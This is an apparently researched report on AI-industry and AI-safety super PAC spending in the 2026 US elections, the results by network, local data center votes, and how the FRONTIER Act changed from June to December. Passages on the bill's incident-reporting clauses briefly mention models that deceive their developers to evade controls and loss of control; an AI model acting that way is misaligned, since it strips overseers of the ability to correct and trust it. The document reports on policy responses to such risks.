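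Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) quotes an anonymous Democratic fundraiser as saying of the group's leaders, "They're trying to hide right now." It also describes the group as "hemorrhaging donors," which goes further than the public evidence supports. One couple canceled a promised donation and one smaller donor expressed regret, but neither is known to have asked for earlier gifts back.

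### The revolt at OpenAI

Much of the pressure on Brockman came from his own colleagues. In a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the company's public answer for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal messages.

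OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It also said groups working on AI policy should not use astroturfing, which means paying for what looks like spontaneous public support. One researcher was glad to have a statement that employees could show to congressional staff.

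Transformer found that the statement left out Lehane's role in starting the network. He had advised on creating its super PACs and its nonprofit, Build American AI, though OpenAI said he was no longer involved. Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit, had told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had ever given money. Build American AI can keep its donors secret, so public filings can't show whether OpenAI was one of them. Leamer also wrote that the super PAC funds his group, and he may have been thinking of the Brockmans' gifts to the super PAC when he named OpenAI.

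Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous fake accounts on X. In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Leading the Future.

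Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the staff revolt was part of the reason Brockman canceled the second gift. Brockman himself cited distraction, and did not say he had changed his mind about the network's aims. He had written in 2025 that supporting AI did not mean opposing regulation.

In late September Brockman also signed Trump's voluntary safety accord on OpenAI's behalf, promising to work with "independent auditors." Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, contrasted this with Leading the Future's opposition to rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI. The contrast is fair in that the network was still spending Brockman's money. But he had made the gift in 2025, and by the time Rozen wrote he had decided against another.

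### The move to safe seats

A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending over the whole election cycle had gone to contested general election races. That figure includes spending by Leading the Future's rivals. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Five percent of that combined spending is about $3 million, which is very little for the races that would decide control of Congress.

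The percentage somewhat overstates the retreat, because spending on the fight over Bores made the total much larger. Leading the Future's spending in the month to mid-October is better evidence. It spent about $4.65 million, mostly on uncompetitive races.

The network could have afforded to spend more. Hashim and Irwin counted over $20 million in cash, while Sledge put the figure at $34 million across the network. The two counts may cover different committees or dates, but either amount would have paid for advertising in several close House races.

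Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Candidates in close races had the most to lose from a connection with the industry, since their opponents could use it against them. The network may also have avoided close races because it needed friends in both parties. An advertisement in a contested race makes enemies by helping one party take a seat from the other, while praise for a safe incumbent offends almost nobody. The network told Curi that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about the subject should be "building a broad coalition for action." By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. The filings can't show which reason mattered more.

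Leading the Future still backed a candidate in at least one close race, Republican Jay Feely in Arizona's 1st district. The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The network backed candidates in at least 48 House and Senate races, and many of them agreed with its original aims. Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, said in March that he wanted a federal law to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese account of Rozen's report. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington State, also Republicans, wrote on their campaign websites that they opposed overly strict regulation of the industry.

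Other choices were harder to predict. In May, the network endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needed regulation, for reasons including privacy, security, jobs and the environment, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). Moran was the most surprising choice, and Hashim and Irwin saw the money for him as a sign that the network had strayed far from its mission.

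That is a lot to infer from $200,000, which was less than 1% of the $28.4 million the network had spent by then. Moran holds a safe Republican seat in East Texas, so supporting him was a cheap way for the network to show that it did not oppose every safety rule. The network had judged Bores much more harshly.

The network also made its spending harder to follow. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny. The FEC did not have enough members to act on the allegation.

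### What the network asked for

Leading the Future's public positions changed less than its choice of candidates.

| Date | What the network said or paid for |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opposed policies that "stifle innovation" or delay AI's benefits |
| November 2025 | Began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws |
| May 2026 | Called for a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" in place of state-by-state rules |
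| By June 2026 | Endorsed New York's RAISE Act and, through its nonprofit, Illinois's SB 315 |
| October 2026 | Said it supported politicians who would work together on a strong, responsible national framework |

The record shows no change in the network's policy on preemption. When the November 2025 campaign began, Leamer said the public wanted "a uniform national approach to AI" (quoted in Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025). Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, was still asking for a national framework eleven months later. The nonprofit has also run social media ads urging Congress to set one standard instead of leaving the rules to each state.

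The network did change its tone. It started out calling itself a "counterforce," but by October 2026 Hunt was describing the regulation it wanted as strong and responsible, terms its opponents could also have used.

The network came closest to changing its policy on catastrophic risk when it endorsed the New York and Illinois laws. Both laws cover frontier models, and the network had spent months warning against a patchwork of state laws. But the nonprofit endorsed the Illinois bill only after the legislature had passed it, and Governor Hochul had signed New York's RAISE Act the previous December, so the network was accepting laws it could no longer stop. The endorsements also came before OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so the summer's incidents cannot explain them.

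The network had changed its tactics but not its policy. It had stopped attacking supporters of regulation and begun helping a few of them, but it had not asked Congress for a different law. In its October statements, it did not endorse Moran's bill or name any test, audit or reporting duty that a federal law should impose on AI companies.

The network has never said what its national framework should contain, so it could later support a strict federal bill or a very weak one without contradicting itself. This makes any change in its position harder to detect. Hashim and Irwin argue that its old position, preemption without an equivalent federal standard, has become "untenable," but the network has not publicly given it up.

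### OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz drift apart

OpenAI's position changed more. In January 2026, Lehane's proposals for midterm candidates included free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker for productivity gains, according to Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*. That spring, the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees expressed disappointment, it dropped its support and endorsed the much stronger SB 315.

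OpenAI then suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could become the model for a federal law. Lehane called this "reverse federalism." By October, according to 鉅亨網, the company was asking for binding national rules that would vary with a model's abilities and risks, and it said voluntary promises were not enough. Binding rules don't have to include government approval before a release, so OpenAI had not necessarily reversed Altman's 2025 position. But it had changed its policy on state safety laws since opposing SB 1047, and that change began before the break-ins became public.

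Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that OpenAI was praising regulation through state laws while its president helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that wanted to preempt those laws. The two positions are closer than they sound, because if several states pass similar laws, Congress can copy them into a federal law that overrides the originals. Companies would then have the single set of rules that Leading the Future wants. The main difference is that OpenAI has named the state laws it would have Congress copy.

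Andreessen Horowitz has long argued against state AI laws and shows no sign of having changed its position. The American Innovators Network, another group it backs, opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315, the laws that Leading the Future and its nonprofit endorsed. The firm declined to comment when Transformer asked about this.

The super PAC therefore had to please two sets of donors who disagreed. Transformer reported that the super PAC wrote friendlier messages about the state laws OpenAI liked while still funding candidates who opposed strict regulation. Brockman's withdrawal may have reduced the need to satisfy both sides. Andreessen and Horowitz were already the largest donors, and they will have even more influence if the network asks them to pay for its next campaign. Hashim and Irwin expect the remaining donors to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan.

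### Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and the attack on AI money

Leading the Future's money also prompted donors on the other side to give. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October, according to an analysis shared with Curi. That exceeds Leading the Future's $28.4 million, but the $48 million covers many separate donors and may include money that groups had raised but not spent.

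Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, crypto money had too much influence on candidates. The super PAC's threat was supposed to keep politicians quiet, but it motivated donors like him to help them speak out. He gave to politicians in both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously.

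Guardrails Alliance began attacking candidates for having the industry's support. The group had little money in June, but by mid-October its super PAC and nonprofit had raised a combined $11.7 million. In October it announced its first general election advertisements, worth $1.2 million, against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) names them as Feely, Montana Republican Aaron Flint and California Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez.

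Shaunna Thomas, the group's executive director, said the election would test whether candidates who take AI industry money and oppose real regulation lose, and whether people clearly understand the money as a central factor. The money's role is hard to prove in any single race, but the group only needs other politicians to believe it mattered. Guardrails wants candidates to fear accepting the AI industry's help, much as Fairshake made them afraid to oppose the crypto industry.

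Candidates can't refuse a super PAC's help, because super PACs act independently of them. They can only denounce the advertisements. This limits what politicians promise when they sign the pledge against Leading the Future's money in QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*. QuitGPT, which organized a boycott of ChatGPT, wrote that there was "no higher priority than making LTF toxic." It gathered more than 50 organizations, including the Sunrise Movement and Indivisible. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan signed, as did Angela Gonzales-Torres, Gomez's opponent. Markey and Casar gave up very little by signing, since the network was never likely to support them.

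Most of the signers' published reasons concern corporate power, jobs, surveillance and data centers, so opposition to Leading the Future was broader than support for frontier safety laws. Ryan also mentioned models that commit "felony-level cyberattacks," and Tom Perriello, a House candidate in Virginia, wrote about existential risk. The campaign's slogans are also imprecise. QuitGPT describes the super PAC as a creation of "ChatGPT & Palantir," but the known money came from Brockman and from a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir cofounder, and OpenAI denies contributing.

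Tomorrow Together, another new safety group, announced $4 million in spending in October. It is a Democratic group that attacks Republicans over AI in close races, according to a Politico report cited by Hashim and Irwin. Hashim and Irwin do not name the group's donors. Because Leading the Future had mostly moved to safe seats, Tomorrow Together had less reason to fear that the industry would spend heavily in response.

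Public First, the older safety network, mainly spends money supporting its allies. In October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, in addition to its summer project for friendly Republicans. This approach depends on Republicans believing that safety advocates will keep supporting them, and Tomorrow Together's advertisements give them a reason to doubt it.

Guardrails attacks members of both parties, but if it chooses targets by who paid for their advertisements, it can attack politicians who want regulation. By that test, Moran would count as an industry candidate despite his kill switch bill. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus's political committee defended Gomez as someone who had been fighting for AI safeguards. Other Democrats warned that attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate. That warning hardly applied to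 Gomez, whose opponent was a democratic socialist, but it would matter in a close district.

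## What the money achieved in the November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, won a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, and gained six governorships, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. AI super PACs had spent more than $70 million over the election cycle. In close races, most of the candidates they helped or attacked did about as well as the rest of their party, so it is hard to tell what effect the money had.

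### Who spent how much

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending at $72.3 million as of November 6, including the primaries. Industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favor more regulation spent $44.4 million.

Both figures come from Transformer's campaign finance tracker. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer picks the committees itself, using FEC filings, news reports and company disclosures to find those with known ties to the AI industry. It groups committees that share funders and labels each committee "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety." A program collects their latest FEC filings every six hours.

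Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, thinks these labels hide an important difference and divides the "pro-safety" committees in two. The Public First network wants binding rules for frontier models because it believes advanced AI could be catastrophic. Gage calls Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together "AI Populists," who think "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology." So the $44.4 million can't all be counted as spending by people who fear a catastrophe.

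The pro-regulation side outspent the industry by $16.5 million, but much of that gap comes from the New York race of Alex Bores, who lost. Public First outspent Leading the Future there by about $5 million, or by about $11 million if all of Bores's outside supporters are included.

Other counts are higher. Molly White's tracker shows AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin gave a figure of $28.4 million for Leading the Future alone, more than Gage's total for the whole industry side three weeks later. The counts also differ on the money behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It was $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker, nearly $4.1 million by White's count and $4.8 million in press reports. Some of these figures may include committees, periods or payments that others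 leave out.

The committees' post-election reports to the FEC were due on December 3. The reports cover mid-October to late November and may include late bills and donations missing from the November 6 totals, so those totals are provisional until updated with these filings. The reports should also show whether anyone gave to Leading the Future after its quarter without new donations.

*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $212 million supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, which is far more than even the highest count. Paxton lost by about 12 points.

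### Results by network

The table shows the general election results of the candidates who matter most for judging each group. It leaves out the many winners Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Group | Its side won | Its side lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina), Aaron Flint (R, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina), Jay Feely (R, Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (D, California) |
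| Public First | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (D, California), Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas), Alex Mealer (R, Texas), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama), Scott Singer (R, Florida) |
| Tomorrow Together | Defeated Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan (all R) | None |
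| Guardrails Alliance | Defeated Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout (all R) and Gomez (D) | None |

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered, and names three: Graham's, Flint's and Buckhout's. That is roughly right, but the network also backed Feely, who lost a close race in Arizona, and Moskowitz, who won. Gage lists Moskowitz's win separately from the network's safe seats, which suggests that his race was not a safe one. With both included, the record is one win in five. However, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the $509,000 for Buckhout went into her March primary, which she won. The only AI group White lists in her general election race is Guardrails Alliance, which spent $612,000 against her.

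Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan. That is hard to reconcile with the $4.8 million spent for Graham, unless some of that money was spent during the primary runoff or South Carolina still counted as safe when the network paid. Both are plausible. South Carolina rarely elects Democrats to the Senate, so the network could easily have considered the seat safe.

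Public First's results divided almost entirely by party. All four of its Democrats in the table won, and four of its five Republicans lost. Some of those Republicans had won their primaries with the network's support. It spent $960,000 to help Marques in his Alabama primary, and he won the nomination but lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. The network also spent its $263,000 for Ricketts on his primary. In the general election, the crypto industry's Fairshake network gave him much more help, spending $13.5 million against his independent opponent.

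In Florida's 25th district, the networks' choices were the reverse of what one might expect. The industry's network backed Moskowitz, the Democrat, who won, and Public First backed Singer, a Republican.

Of the candidates in the table whom the two main networks supported, five of the six Democrats and one of the nine Republicans won. The sixth Democrat, Gomez, lost to another Democrat. One could have predicted nearly all of these results from the candidates' parties, without knowing which network had paid for the advertisements.

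Another pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on four Republican Senate candidates, in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas. All four lost. Unusually, the group's Kansas ad was about AI, promoting the technology and warning that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit." Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Michigan seat, had campaigned for a ban on superintelligent AI.

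### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

| Fairshake's races | Won | Win rate |
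|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was favored | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All races in White's count | 84 of 92 | 91% |

The overall win rate is high because four-fifths of the races were never in doubt. If Fairshake had given a few thousand dollars each to another 100 certain winners, its rate would have risen to 96% without changing any result. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost, so its win rate is much lower when races are weighted by money. White counted one fewer race and two fewer wins than the spokesman did, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

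Leading the Future's record looks much the same. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and two had not yet faced voters, according to the CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. That is 96% of the decided races. But Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* pointed out that two of the network's Texas candidates, Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, easily won the majority needed to avoid a runoff. The network had spent nearly $1.3 million on them.

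The network's candidates won at most 20% of November's close races, but it could still advertise a much higher overall win rate. It backed candidates in at least 48 races, and six of them are known to have lost: the five in the table and Jesse Jackson Jr. in his Illinois primary. If all the others won, the overall rate would be 88%.

The perfect records of the two newer groups need the same treatment. Gage counts 11 defeated targets out of 11, but Husted, a senator from Ohio, was on both lists, so ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. White listed 12 competitive races with crypto or AI money that had a result by the morning after the election, and Democrats won 11 of them. At that rate, nine Republicans picked at random from similar races would all lose nearly half the time. This calculation treats the races as independent, but a national swing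 affects them all in the same direction, which makes nine losses even more likely.

### The Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance had attacked Republicans in about six of them, so Democrats won the great majority without the two groups' help. They also won Senate seats where AI groups spent little or nothing. James Talarico won in Texas, where White lists crypto money but none from AI committees, and a Democrat flipped a Kansas seat on which Alliance for a Better Future had spent $81,000. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline," but given these other results, AI isn't needed to explain Graham's defeat.

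Candidates and parties also ran their own advertisements about the technology industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found such messages from Democrats and their allies in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It cites estimates that these messages cost $60 million in total, nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent. One of the advertisements attacked Buckhout for her AI super PAC support, the same message Guardrails Alliance wanted voters to hear. The result doesn't show whether the advertisement, Guardrails Alliance, or neither persuaded anyone.

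Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to be tougher on the industry, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their polling showed that it worked. That is reasonable evidence of what campaigns believed, but the election results offer less support for the theory. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats who advertised about data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. It's also possible that Democrats in the hardest districts were the most likely to try a new message, in which case the advertisements could have helped them even though they did worse than average.

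The governors' races show that a candidate's position on data centers could do little to decide the result. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Democratic adviser took their shift as a sign of public resistance.

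To find out whether the AI money changed votes, a researcher would need to compare seats where AI groups spent money with seats where they didn't. Before the spending began, the seats would need to have had similar past results, similar ratings from independent forecasters and the same kind of candidate. The researcher would compare changes in each party's share of the vote, because a two-point shift in a race decided by ten points wouldn't show up in a list of winners. The committees chose their own races, though, and Tomorrow Together presumably chose Republicans it thought could lose, so a fair comparison would use equally vulnerable Republicans whom it left alone. The best test would be for a committee to run its advertisements in some randomly chosen media markets and not in others.

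Many of the advertisements had nothing to do with AI, so even a measure of their effect on votes would not show what voters think of AI law. Bellingcat, an investigative news organization, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Leading the Future's Democratic arm promoted Ben McAdams, a House candidate in Utah, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican arm praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior."

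Party can't explain the result of a race between two Democrats. In Los Angeles, Angela Gonzales-Torres beat Gomez after repeatedly attacking him for the AI super PAC money spent on his behalf, according to Merchant. Her win is better evidence that the industry's support can hurt a candidate than any of the Republican defeats. But she also ran to Gomez's left on other issues. And in New York's June primary, Bores lost even though he had by far the most support from AI safety groups of any Democrat.

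### What the exit poll measured

NBC's exit poll asked voters how much AI and data centers had mattered when they chose candidates, and 56% rated the issue as crucial or major. Supporters of regulation widely quoted the figure. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy."

The question let voters rate each issue separately, so a voter could call all of them crucial. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that more voters gave high ratings to corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than to AI and data centers. Adam Kovacevich of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress pointed out that AI and data centers had the lowest ratings of the five issues in the poll. Merchant replied that 23%, apparently the share who chose the strongest answer, was "really high," and that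 voters see economic inequality, the data center boom and billionaires' election spending as connected.

Both have a point. Ranking last of five issues matters less if the other four include a war and rising prices, but a 56% rating doesn't mean 56% of people based their vote on AI. Polls that made voters pick a single issue found far lower numbers. In NBC's October poll, 3% chose data centers, and in a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican firm, 1% named AI as the main reason for their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

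The poll's wording also makes it hard to tell how many voters cared about catastrophic risk. Most accounts say it asked about "AI and data centers," while Reason says it asked about "AI data centers." If Reason is right, the responses may reveal almost nothing about voters' views on AI models. Even if the other accounts are right, voters worried about electricity bills, finding work or human extinction could all have given the same answer, as could any voters who considered AI important because they wanted more of it.

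### The local votes on data centers

The results on data centers themselves were clearer. Of 41 local measures in ten states, 40 went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased their construction, according to Mills. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement that would have covered data centers and other developments.

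Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans. Four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

The result is impressive, but these places are not a representative sample of the country. Two-thirds of the measures were in two states, and people mostly put such questions on the ballot where there is already a fight over a project. The opposition seems to cross party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a *Newsweek* event that Democrats and Republicans had voted much alike in the places that passed restrictions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building a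 data center in their own community.

The reasons voters gave were mostly local. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. No measure addressed catastrophic risk from AI. A ban in Granville does not make any AI model safer, since a company can train the same model in another town. Voters could reasonably support a data center for its tax revenue or oppose it for its noise, whether or not they feared a loss of control over AI.

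Worry about AI may still have affected some of these votes. Persily thought wider anxieties influenced how people saw data centers. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, said people in focus groups had called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser who spoke about the governors, said voters felt the world was "less and less in their control." This fear about AI and the people who own it is much broader than the fear that a model will escape its operators or help someone build a weapon, and a politician could respond to it with job training or lower electricity bills.

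### How the networks explained the results and what they plan for 2028

Leading the Future did not claim victory, but said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares." It starts the next cycle with just over $20 million, and now that the Brockmans have withdrawn, its plans depend heavily on Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Stan, Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

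Leading the Future also has a less frightening example to point to than it did in 2025. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat whose 2024 defeat established Fairshake's reputation, won a Senate seat again in November, although the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to stop him. In 2024 Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong called opposing crypto "a good way to end your career." White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. Leading the Future adopted Fairshake's threat but has little record of its own to back it up. It has allies in safe seats who will be in Congress for years. Most would have won without its help, so they probably owe it little, but they have some reason to answer its calls.

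Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," which is fair in that the industry failed to win close races. Brad Carson's statement, "We showed our might," is harder to accept, because Public First's own candidates won or lost with their parties. The network wants both parties to support safety rules, but it now has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it spent money to elect. It still needs Republicans, because Senate Democrats, with 56 seats, need four votes from the other party to end debate on most bills.

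Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI industry employees and teachers' unions, said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic." Five candidates it targeted lost, which will help it reach that goal whether or not it caused any of the defeats, much as Fairshake benefited from Brown's narrow loss in 2024. Candidates in 2028 who look only at the list of who lost may decide that the industry's help is not worth having.

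## How the bills in Congress grew stricter, June to December 2026

In June 2026 the main House proposal on frontier AI would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. By early December Congress had three serious frontier bills, and none of them would override a stronger state law. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, changed her position during this period, sponsoring the June proposal and then one of the December bills.

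### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat to sponsor an AI bill that would override state laws. He persuaded Trahan, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On June 4, the two of them and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

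The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models. It would have left states most of their power over how companies use AI and sell it to consumers, as the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it set federal requirements for developers in exchange for limiting the states. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to write and follow plans for reducing catastrophic risks. They would also have had to report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

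Each of these developers would also have had to hire a private auditor, which the draft called an independent verification organization, licensed by CAISI. The auditor would judge whether the company's plan reduced the risk to an acceptable level, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The draft was stricter than state law on this point, because California's SB 53 does not test a plan's quality, but it was weaker on others. CAISI's own standards would have been voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the list of reportable incidents left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, which the California and New York laws include.

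The draft satisfied almost nobody except its sponsors. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry critics complained of an "aggressive auditing regime," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte could not count on his own party either, since the Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter."

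### The July bill

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a narrower and tougher bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The July bill dealt only with frontier AI and left out the workforce, cybersecurity and research funding, which the June draft had also covered. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

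Obernolte kept a national rule on the subjects that mattered most to frontier developers, so states could not have made their own rules for these companies on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. Trahan could answer that states would keep the power to regulate everything else.

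Obernolte made concessions on most other clauses. The June draft relied on CAISI's voluntary standards, but the July bill would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with the power to write binding rules on what a safety plan must contain and who may audit it. Companies would have had to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that the sponsors also filled the gap on deception. A company would have had to report a model that deceived it to get around controls, a loss of control, or the theft of a model, even if nobody was harmed.

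The bill also gave the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who violated such an order could have faced a fine of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA, a service that summarizes legislation. The fine in the June draft was $1 million per violation. Agreeing to this power was a large concession for a Republican who had set out to stop a patchwork of state rules.

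Trahan also lost the whistleblower protections, which were in the June draft but not in the July bill. The audits applied only to the very largest developers. PRIA gives the bill's size thresholds as $50 million and $5 billion in revenue, but *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. The sponsor's account is probably right, and the difference matters because a revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

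The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, supported the new bill, and Trahan called it "the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced," in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Her claim was debatable even then, because the bill Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in 2025 would keep an advanced model off the market until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

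The break-in at Hugging Face can have had little influence on the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text is time-stamped the morning of July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, and the sponsors had been collecting comments since June. They did use the incident to promote the bill. The incident had a clearer effect in August, when Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, asked for new language on containing AI models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

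Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that House leaders had not yet brought any of the 11 bills to the floor.

### Trahan drops the override

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later (press release, Targeted News Service). The new version would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

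Judged by what a politician will sponsor, Trahan's shift is one of the clearest policy changes of 2026. She backed suspending state laws on AI development in June, displacing some of them in July, and keeping all the stronger ones in November. Obernolte lost the Democratic partner he had spent months looking for, and Trahan's bill could no longer claim bipartisan support, which had been the main reason to accept preemption.

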